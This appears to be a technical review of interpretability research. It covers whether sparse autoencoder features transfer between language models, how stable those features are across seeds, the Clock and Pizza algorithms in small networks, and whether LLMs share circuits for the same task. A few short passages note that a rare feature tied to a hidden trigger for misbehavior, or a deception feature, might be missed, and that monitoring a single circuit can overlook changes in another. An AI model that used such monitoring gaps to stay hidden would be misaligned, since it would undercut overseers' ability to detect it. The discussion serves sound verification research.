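Some SAE suites are trained on base models, some on instruction-tuned models, and some on both. *Qwen-Scope* trains on the base version of six of its seven models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains on the instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models, including two sizes whose base versions *Qwen-Scope* covers. Google DeepMind provides separate SAEs to download for the base and instruction-tuned versions of each Gemma 3 model. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes the SAEs for the smallest chat model as "finetuned on" that model, which suggests that their training continued from existing SAEs.

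A separate SAE for the chat version is worth having if chat training adds features. The base model's SAE has no entry for a feature that first appears during chat training, so when that feature is active, the SAE can only approximate it with other entries or leave it in the reconstruction error. Crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once, are a more direct way to look for such features.

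### Carrying an SAE to a larger model

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved whole SAEs between models of different sizes. They also produced the transferred vectors for Bulgarian and other languages.

They fitted two linear maps, called stitches, one from the small model's activations to the large model's and one in the opposite direction. The training loss penalizes errors in predicting the other model's activations. It also penalizes a round trip, from one model to the other and back, that ends far from where it started. The small model's SAE can then run on the large model in three steps:

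1. Map the large model's activation down to the small model.
2. Apply the SAE.
3. Map the reconstruction back up.

Because the maps are linear, all three steps collapse into a single new SAE for the large model. If P↓ is the matrix that maps down and P↑ the one that maps up, its encoder and decoder are

W₁′ = P↓W₁

W₂′ = W₂P↑

and the b vectors change to match. In the two-dimensional example, the map turns (−4, 3) back into (3, 4), which activates the "Paris" entry as it should. In the new dictionary, that entry becomes (−0.8, 0.6), and 5 × (−0.8, 0.6) gives (−4, 3).

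Chen and colleagues tested the linear maps on pairs of models from the same family. They ran the early layers of one model, mapped its activations into the other model, and let that model's later layers finish the prediction. GPT-2 medium has a next-token loss of 2.77 (lower is better). When it worked from GPT-2 small's activations, its loss was 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small's own 3.07. Gemma-2-9B's loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28 when it worked from Gemma-2-2B's activations, which is worse than Gemma-2-2B's own 2.52. In the opposite direction, Gemma-2-2B's loss rose only from 2.52 to 2.73. A linear map therefore preserves much of what the models have in common, but the larger model can't recover its full performance from the smaller model's activations.

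The SAEs lost accuracy too. Chen and colleagues report that the share of unexplained variation rose from 21% to 42% in the transfer from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. Part of the reason is that Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 numbers and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so the transferred SAE can detect and write features in at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions.

A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for further training. Chen and colleagues transferred an SAE from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M and trained it further on the larger model. It explained around 90% of the variation after 30–50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch. That figure includes fitting the maps but not collecting the activations, which can be a large part of the work. It also excludes training the small model's SAE, so the method saves computation only for someone who already has that SAE or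 needs SAEs for both models. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved.

The saving was found in a pair of very small models in the same family. Chen and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-2, but did not test this kind of training on models with billions of parameters or from different families.

### Which features carried over poorly

Chen and colleagues divided GPT-2's features into structural and semantic ones. They asked a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features that were active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and features that were active on only some versions, such as one for food, as semantic.

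To measure how well a feature transferred, the researchers multiplied its activation at each token by how much its dictionary entry raises the score of the actual next token. They calculated this product in both models across many tokens and correlated the results. A high correlation means that the feature supports the same predictions at the same places in both models.

Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features made up a disproportionate share of both the best and the worst transfers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model uses its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings and handles basic language structure much as a smaller one does. The distinction between structural and semantic features is rough, because it depends on how well another model rewrites the sentences. If it holds up, it is a problem for verification, because a feature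 for deception or dangerous chemistry would be semantic and might not transfer well.

A few features with known functions kept them after the transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Two were entropy features, which have large weights but point mostly in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero. Another switches off an attention head by making it attend to the marker at the start of the text. It still had this effect on one head in GPT-2 medium, but it had the opposite effect on another, and Chen and colleagues could not explain why.

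### Matching features between separately trained models

Transferring an SAE tests whether the second model has the features that researchers found in the first. Another approach is to train an SAE on each model independently and check whether the features match.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues also compared single neurons. They found that only 1–5% were common to GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's random starting weights. The models may still have learned the same concepts, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and two models could divide the same concepts among their neurons differently.

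SAEs are supposed to separate those concepts, so Lan and colleagues compared SAE features instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record how active each feature is at each token.
2. Pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
3. Discard the pairs that look unreliable.
4. Compare the geometry of the remaining features, using their dictionary entries.

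The last step compares the paired features using two scores, SVCCA and RSA. SVCCA finds the linear combinations of each model's coordinates that correlate most strongly across the paired features, then averages those correlations. RSA measures whether the relative distances between features are similar in both models. For example, if the feature for "January" is closer to the one for "February" than to the one for "rage" in one model, the same should be true in the other. Neither score changes if one model's space is rotated.

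Lan and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features from layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B with those from layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B and found an SVCCA score of 0.70. Random pairings of the same features scored 0.009. The RSA score was much lower, at 0.195, although random pairings scored almost exactly zero. One explanation is that SVCCA can compensate when one model stretches some directions more than others, whereas stretching changes the distances that RSA compares.

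Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.3 on SVCCA, even though both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. This doesn't show they have less in common than the two Gemma models, because Lan and colleagues compared the Llama models at layer 25, and later layers scored lower than middle layers in the other families too. The two Llama SAEs also had different dictionary sizes and different functions σ, while the two Gemma SAEs came from the same suite.

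Agreement also varied by subject. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, features for emotions scored 0.83 and those for countries scored 0.72. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, emotions scored 0.60, but countries scored only 0.39, which was not significantly better than random pairings of the same features. Some of these groups contain only 20 to 40 features, so the exact scores are unreliable.

### How filtering and tokenizers raise the scores

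The scores cover only a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues discarded features whose strongest activations included punctuation, spaces or padding. They kept only pairs that shared at least one word among the five tokens that activated each feature most, and they removed cases in which several features had the same partner. This filtering typically left about 20% of the pairs, and 7% for the two Llama models.

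These filters are meant to prevent false matches. A feature active on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" may be tracking names, while one active on the mark in "that cat ate!" may be tracking food, so pairing them would be a mistake. But removing doubtful pairs also raises the score. In one comparison between two SAEs for the same small model, SVCCA rose from 0.73 to 0.94 when Lan and colleagues removed features for full stops and padding. Removing features for randomly chosen tokens made no difference.

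The models in each comparison also had the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because the method correlates activations token by token. Models with the same tokenizer usually come from the same developer and often have similar training data, so these pairs are probably more alike than two models chosen at random. Other researchers have matched SAE features between transformers and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, so the method isn't limited to similar models.

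The results support a modest kind of universality, in which some features in each dictionary have counterparts in the other model, and the counterparts are arranged similarly. Lan and colleagues draw the same conclusion and say their results leave the unmatched features unexplained. Those features might exist in only one of the models, or in both but be missing from one of the SAEs.

### Two SAEs on the same layer

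The second possibility is serious. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same layer of the same model with the same data, changing only the random seed. If SAEs simply uncovered the features a model uses, the two dictionaries in each pair should have been nearly identical apart from the order of their entries.

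To compare them, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the entries one to one so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder and once on the decoder, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, a fairly generous standard in a space where random directions are almost at right angles.

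Two SAEs trained on the same feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, shared only 30% of their features. Two trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 32,768 entries, shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features look meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it predicted its activations well. The feature paired with it in the other SAE was active on small groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE could have concluded that the model has no feature for those citations.

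Paulo and Belrose found more overlap when they trained the SAEs for longer, and less when they used larger dictionaries or more active entries. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared, but those studies used smaller dictionaries and ReLU.

In a similar check, Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70M. The SVCCA score for the same layer averaged 0.376, well below the 0.70 they found between two different Gemma models. The Pythia SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the publicly released SAEs, so poor training probably explains much of the difference. Two better-matched SAEs for a one-layer model scored 0.94. The score can therefore vary more with the quality of the SAEs than with the choice of models.

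Shared seeds can make SAEs look more similar than they would if trained independently. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so any two with the same dimensions would have begun training with the same random weights. This could inflate the measured similarity between layers of one model, or between its base and chat versions.

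Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses. If they are right, one can't infer much from the 30% figure about how similar two models are, but it does mean that a mismatch between two models' dictionaries is weak evidence that the models differ.

### What the unstable features contain

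Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the disagreement between seeds matters less than it seems, because the features that change from one SAE to the next contribute little. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

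They then deleted features from the SAE's reconstruction and measured the damage. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so they deleted four unstable features for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Deleting stable features still did far more harm, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when it ran on that reconstruction.

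Unstable features tend to respond to spelling, for example to words that start with "Tor" or contain "cran", while stable features more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles or meanings. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically generated descriptions of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features are less arbitrary as a group than they are one by one. Suppose one SAE contains the entries (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains these:

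(2/3, 2/3, −1/3)

(−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

(2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The highest cosine similarity between an entry in one set and an entry in the other is 2/3, just below the cutoff of 0.7. A matching test would therefore find no shared features between the SAEs, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space and differ only in their axes.

Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2, where the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features described a second SAE's unstable features almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset whose true features they knew. SAEs reliably found the features that pointed in independent directions. When 20 features lay in a single plane, the SAEs recovered the plane but usually divided it up differently each time.

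This is good evidence for one cause of instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it explains every unstable feature. By their measure, the unstable features in GPT-2 spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 available dimensions, so knowing the shared region narrows down an individual feature much less than in the artificial example.

The amount of instability depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2:

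| Type of SAE | Average active entries | Variation explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU SAEs are the most stable but give the least accurate reconstructions. JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope use, comes close to TopK in accuracy with about a third as many unstable features. In the main TopK setting, more training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

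These figures look much better than those of Paulo and Belrose, partly because the two studies used different counting methods. Gerasimov and colleagues classify a feature that reappears in half of all SAEs as neither stable nor unstable, but in any one comparison it has an even chance of counting as unshared. Paulo and Belrose also required both the encoder and the decoder to match. The newer study did not include a model as large as Llama 3 8B. With dictionaries of 65,536 entries, only 2% of features were unstable in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 47% in a layer of Pythia-160M, so the result for one model does not reliably predict the result for another.

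The reply is reassuring for someone who wants to know roughly what a model represents, but less so for someone looking for a rare danger. The deletion test measures the average effect over ordinary text, so a feature that is almost never active has little influence on the result. The feature that responds to a hidden trigger for misbehavior could be this rare, since the trigger might be a particular string of characters that hardly ever occurs. An SAE trained with a different seed might not contain that feature.

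Testing whether features are stable across seeds can also expose those that only seem meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatically generated descriptions of the SAE features could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared when the seed changed. A plausible description therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a feature, let alone that two models have learned the same one.

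Researchers can reduce the problem by combining SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This method takes several times the compute, since every layer needs several SAEs. Training even one extra SAE per model would make comparisons between models easier to interpret, because it would show how much two SAEs for the same model agree. If that agreement is only 30%, a 30% overlap between two different models, measured the same way, is no evidence that the models differ.

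## Do small networks with the same architecture learn the same algorithm?

Small networks with the same architecture can solve the same task by noticeably different computations, though researchers disagree about whether these count as different algorithms. Small networks are useful for studying this question because researchers can sometimes write down a formula for everything a network does and check it on every possible input. With language models, researchers may find a mismatch between two sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries that comes from the SAEs rather than the models.

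A popular test task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 = 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours. They trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers and kept only the networks that got all the remaining pairs right. They found two algorithms among these networks, the Clock and the Pizza.

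### Two ways to add on a clock face

Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, the number a sits at an angle of 30° × a from the top, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.

The Clock adds the two angles. The number 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°, which makes 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. Because the network stores cosines and sines instead of angles, it has to multiply them:

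cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Attention can do this multiplication because a head multiplies the vectors it copies by weights that also depend on the input. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found the Clock in a one-layer transformer.

The Pizza averages the two points instead. The points for 5 and 9 average to a point in the direction of 7, halfway between the centre and the rim. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on the dial. Doubling also gives the right answer when the average points in the opposite direction from half the sum. The points for 1 and 9 average towards 11 rather than 5, but doubling 11 gives 22, which is 10 on the dial.

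Averaging doesn't require multiplying one input by the other, and doubling an angle requires little more than absolute values, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

An MLP can compute absolute values with ReLU, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Trained networks combine many such terms to get a closer approximation. Zhong and colleagues analyzed an MLP-only network in which 44 neurons processed a single circle.

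The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The points for 3 and 9 average to the centre, which has no direction to double. On a 59-hour clock no two numbers are exactly opposite, but 0 and 29 come close, and their average lies only 3% of the way from the centre to the rim. The network therefore uses several circles with different frequencies. At frequency k, the number a goes to position k × a. At frequency 2, 0 and 29 go to positions 0 and 58, which are neighbours, so their average is almost on the rim. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs, three circles for 91.4%, and all six for every pair.

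### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

The network gives every candidate answer c a score and picks the highest. On a clock with p hours, let w be 360° × k/p. One circle then contributes these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both are highest at the correct answer, but the Pizza has an extra factor, which is the distance of the average from the centre. It depends on a − b, the gap between the two inputs. Here are three sums on a 12-hour dial whose answer is 2:

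| Sum | Hours apart | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues based one of their two measures, "distance irrelevance", on this difference. It compares how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same gap to how much it varies among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the gap almost determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm. The value is typically below 0.4 for Pizza networks and above 0.4 for Clock networks.

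Their other measure, "gradient symmetricity", compares how a score responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The two responses are the same in the Pizza, which uses only the average of the two vectors, but usually differ in the Clock, where the effect of changing a depends on b. The Pizza network they studied most closely had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and a gradient symmetricity of 99%, while the Clock network had 0.85 and 33%.

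### What makes a network switch

To find out what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention. They replaced a head's attention weights M with

αM + (1 − α)J

where every entry of J is 1. At α = 1 the network is an ordinary transformer. At α = 0 each head copies equally from both numbers whatever they are, so attention can't multiply. One-layer networks learned the Pizza at low α and the Clock at high α, with a fairly sharp switch in between. Some networks near the switch may be hybrids that run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

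The switch came at a higher α in wider networks, whose vectors have more entries. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the MLP more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number.

Changing α changes the architecture, so the switch doesn't by itself prove that one architecture can learn both algorithms. The effect of width is better evidence, since models of the same design often differ in width. With ordinary attention, networks of width 128 tended to learn the Clock. After several tries at width 1,024, Zhong and colleagues obtained a network that was a Pizza by both measures. That is only one network, but it had the same design as the Clock networks and solved the same task.

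Many networks seem to have used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

Restricting most of a transformer's weights to −1 and 1, or to −1, 0 and 1, looks like a more drastic change but had less effect. Li (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* and found that both kinds of network added using a few frequencies, much as ordinary networks do, but with more noise. Li had expected that they might find a simpler, more discrete way to add. The paper could not establish which of the known algorithms they used.

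### Using a tool made for the Clock on a Pizza

An analyst who expects the Clock could easily misread a Pizza network. The numbers lie on circles, as they would in a Clock network. When only one circle is active, the Clock's formula explains about 75% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 99% for the Pizza's formula. An analyst who doesn't know about the Pizza might accept the 75% and report that each circle handles all pairs equally well, when it fails on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Another analyst might look for multiplication in the attention layer, find none, and conclude that the network hasn't learned modular addition, although it gets every sum right.

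A probe designed for a Clock network would also fail on a Pizza network. On a 12-hour dial, 1 + 1 and 7 + 7 both make 2. In a Clock network, both sums produce the point for 2 after the attention layer, so a probe that measures how far the activation points towards 2 gives 1 for each. A Pizza network averages the points for the two inputs, which gives the point for 1 in the first sum and the point for 7, on the opposite side of the dial, in the second. The same probe gives 0.87 for 1 + 1 and −0.87 for 7 + 7.

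With a single circle, fitting a linear map between the two networks would not help at this layer. A linear map sends opposite points to opposite points, but this one would have to send both to the same point. A linear map might work at a later layer, after the Pizza network has doubled the angle.

### Other group operations

Addition on a clock is a group operation. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element can be undone. For example, the ways to reorder five cards form a group, and combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

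Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks learn all such operations with one family of algorithms. The network represents each element as a matrix, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. On a clock the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case. Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, called representations, and a network may use any selection of them.

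The selection varies with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues trained four networks to add on a clock with 113 hours, and all four had a test loss close to zero. They used these frequencies:

| Seed | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Only frequency 56 appears twice. A procedure that searches for the important frequencies would work on all of these networks, but a probe fitted to frequency 16 in the first network would detect little in the others.

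The proposed algorithm explained 95–98% of the variation in these networks' outputs. For three networks trained on the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, it explained only 46–68%, so more of the variation could have another explanation.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) offered a different explanation for networks trained on reorderings. A coset is a set of elements that share a property, such as all the reorderings that move the first card to third place. In a circuit built on cosets, the network identifies the cosets that contain the answer and outputs the element that belongs to all of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) states that Stander's team used the same training conditions as Chughtai and colleagues, and that their result refutes the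 claim that all such networks learn the matrix algorithm. This matters for reusing findings, because a finding may turn out to be wrong even for the networks it came from.

### The argument that it is all one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza implement the same, more abstract algorithm, which is based on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the theorem implies that any number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

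This doesn't work directly on a 59-hour clock, because 59 is prime. But each circle can still narrow the answer down to a group of neighbouring numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. On a seven-hour clock, for example, the numbers at frequency 1 go round the circle in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, so if the answer is 5, its neighbourhood is {4, 5, 6}. At frequency 2 the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and the neighbourhood is {1, 5, 2}, which has only 5 in common with the first.

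McCracken and colleagues tested this account on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. The input to almost every first-layer neuron was close to the sum of two simple waves of the same frequency, one in a and one in b. Replacing the neurons with such waves usually left the network's accuracy unchanged, although the later layers of transformers needed additional terms. The account also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and the trained networks fit this prediction well. On a 66-hour clock, where exact cosets exist, the networks tended to learn the frequencies that produce them.

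This is good evidence that the networks share a strategy, but McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits implementing it can be "very different". They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a set of connected points, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the circuits are the same too. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the first-layer MLP neurons by frequency, and examined the input to each group. In a true Clock, all pairs with the same sum should produce the same point, so the points should form a circle, whereas in a Pizza they should fill a disc. Both networks produced a disc, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues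 conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks and compared the input pairs that activated the neurons most. On a scale where 0 means two groups of networks are identical, networks with ordinary and constant attention differed by only 0.03. But they differed by 0.78 on gradient symmetricity, one of the measures from Zhong and colleagues. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call this a very strong difference, although some individual networks overlapped. They also found that a few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention contain the a + b term that a Clock would produce, so attention seems to do some multiplication.

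The Clock and the Pizza may therefore be better described as two ends of a range. This would fit what Zhong and colleagues reported, which included possible hybrids and a Pizza-like pattern that appears early in the training of a Clock network and then gradually fades.

Some architectures produce a different shape. When an MLP receives the vectors for a and b side by side instead of added together, its first layer forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus and the disc as the same family of shapes because a linear projection flattens the torus into the disc. But the projection discards information, so a probe that reads a alone could work on the torus and would fail on the disc, where swapping a and b doesn't change the representation.

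### Whether a shared description helps

The more abstract description helps an analyst decide what to look for. In any of these networks, the analyst can find each neuron's frequency, group the neurons by frequency, and check which numbers each group favours. The finding that the network combines several rough clues also transfers.

The abstract description is much less useful for a tool that reads a particular activation. The probe for "the answer is 2" still fails on the Pizza network, as does the probe for frequency 16 on a network that doesn't use that frequency. Nor can the abstract description be used to predict which sums a network answers with the least confidence, because that depends on whether the scores contain the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. A tool that needs only the abstract description can therefore treat two networks as the same even when a tool that reads activations has to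 treat them differently.

Sun and Toneva tested a way to measure such partial similarity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions directly into the weights of transformers. Four sort the list and check the result, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. They then generated 100 variants of each solution, with different weights and architectures but the same algorithm.

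Their score is high when a model's activations resemble those of the other algorithm's variants about as closely as they resemble those of its own algorithm's variants. Variants of the same solution scored high, different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and sorting solutions compared with counting solutions averaged 0.01. The score thus reflected both the broad difference between sorting and counting and the finer differences among sorting solutions. For trained networks, researchers rarely have a known answer to check such a score against.

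### Many explanations of one network

The dispute about the Clock is partly about how to explain a single set of weights, since both groups examined the same released network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards for a circuit explanation. It used MLPs small enough to check a very large number of candidates.

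One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including these two:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step consistent with its activations, and found 536 valid interpretations per circuit on average.

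They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. To test a match, they used activation patching and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. In a somewhat larger MLP, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off at about four functions. The experiments didn't include transformers, and language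 models are far larger than these networks and trained on far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in them.

This weakens some of the evidence on both sides. Two analysts may find different circuits in networks that learned the same algorithm, because each may have picked one of many valid circuits. They may also find the same circuit in networks whose other valid circuits differ. As with SAEs, repeating the search on one network would give a baseline for comparing two.

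Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts what the network does or lets someone control it. That may be enough for an analyst who wants to change a known behaviour. It works less well for monitoring, because two equally valid circuits can run through different neurons, and an analyst who watches only one could miss a change in the other. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

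## Do large language models use the same circuits for the same task?

Large language models often solve a task with similar types of attention heads, but the heads are at different depths, and the models rely on each type to different degrees. How similar two models look also depends on how a researcher defines "the same circuit".

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In 2023, Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small does this. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, lists the types of attention head they found. Roughly, they work together as follows:

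1. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, which marks the name as repeated. Previous-token heads and induction heads supply similar information by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend from the last word, "to", to the repeated name and write a signal that counts against it.
3. Name-mover heads attend from the last word to the other name and copy it, which raises the score of "Mary".
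4. Negative name-mover heads push the other way and lower that score somewhat.

### Three meanings of "the same circuit"

If two models used the same components for a task, such as the sixth head of layer 9, a researcher could reuse the list of heads found in one model when checking the other. This is plausible for a base model and its chat version. It is much less likely for models trained separately, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

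Two models could instead have heads that play the same roles, such as name movers and S-inhibition heads, but in different layers. A list of the first model's heads would be useless in the second, though the tests that identify each type of head would still work.

Finally, two models could use the same algorithm but carry it out with different types of attention head, or partly with MLPs. For IOI, the algorithm is to rule out the repeated name and copy the other one. A researcher would know what the second model computes but might need new tests to find out which components compute it.

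### The same search in three models

Xu tested whether the roles found in GPT-2 small also matter in three larger models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu wrote 500 IOI prompts using only words that are single tokens in all three models.

For each of four head types, Xu looked for heads with the expected attention pattern. A name mover, for example, should attend from the last word to the correct name more than to the repeated one. Xu then replaced the outputs of the selected heads with their averages over the prompts and counted how often the correct name was still the model's top prediction. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

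| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The search produced a usable result in every model, but the most important type of head was the previous-token head in Pythia, the S-inhibition head in OLMo and the name mover in OLMoE. Xu concludes that researchers should repeat the search in each new model, with all the candidate head types, instead of reusing a circuit found in another model.

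As a control, Xu removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, in ten draws. In OLMoE this lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average, so the 18-point drop from removing name movers is convincing. In OLMo, removing random heads lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, which makes the 17-point drop for name movers much weaker evidence. The ten-draw control doesn't cover the largest effect, the 82-point drop in Pythia from removing previous-token heads. However, removing those heads did not lower Pythia's accuracy on another task, so the model doesn't need them for everything.

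The three models may be more alike than the ranking of head types suggests, because S-inhibition heads seem to matter in all of them. Removing these heads did almost the same damage in Pythia and OLMo. In OLMoE, removing them left accuracy unchanged but cut the gap between the correct name's score and the repeated name's score from 3.95 to 0.95. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed this effect in OLMoE.

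Removing one type of head at a time can also hide what that type does. Pythia did slightly better without its name movers. But when Xu removed the name movers and the S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell to 37.6%, and the model gave the wrong name a higher score on average. Pythia apparently has a second route to the answer in its later layers.

Xu ran similar searches on three other tasks and reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model shared both the main type of head and the size of its effect. This is a demanding standard for agreement. On prompts like "Anna lives in Rome. Tom lives in Paris. Anna lives in", OLMo and OLMoE both relied most on previous-token heads, but they don't count as matching because OLMo lost 32 points without those heads and OLMoE lost 38.

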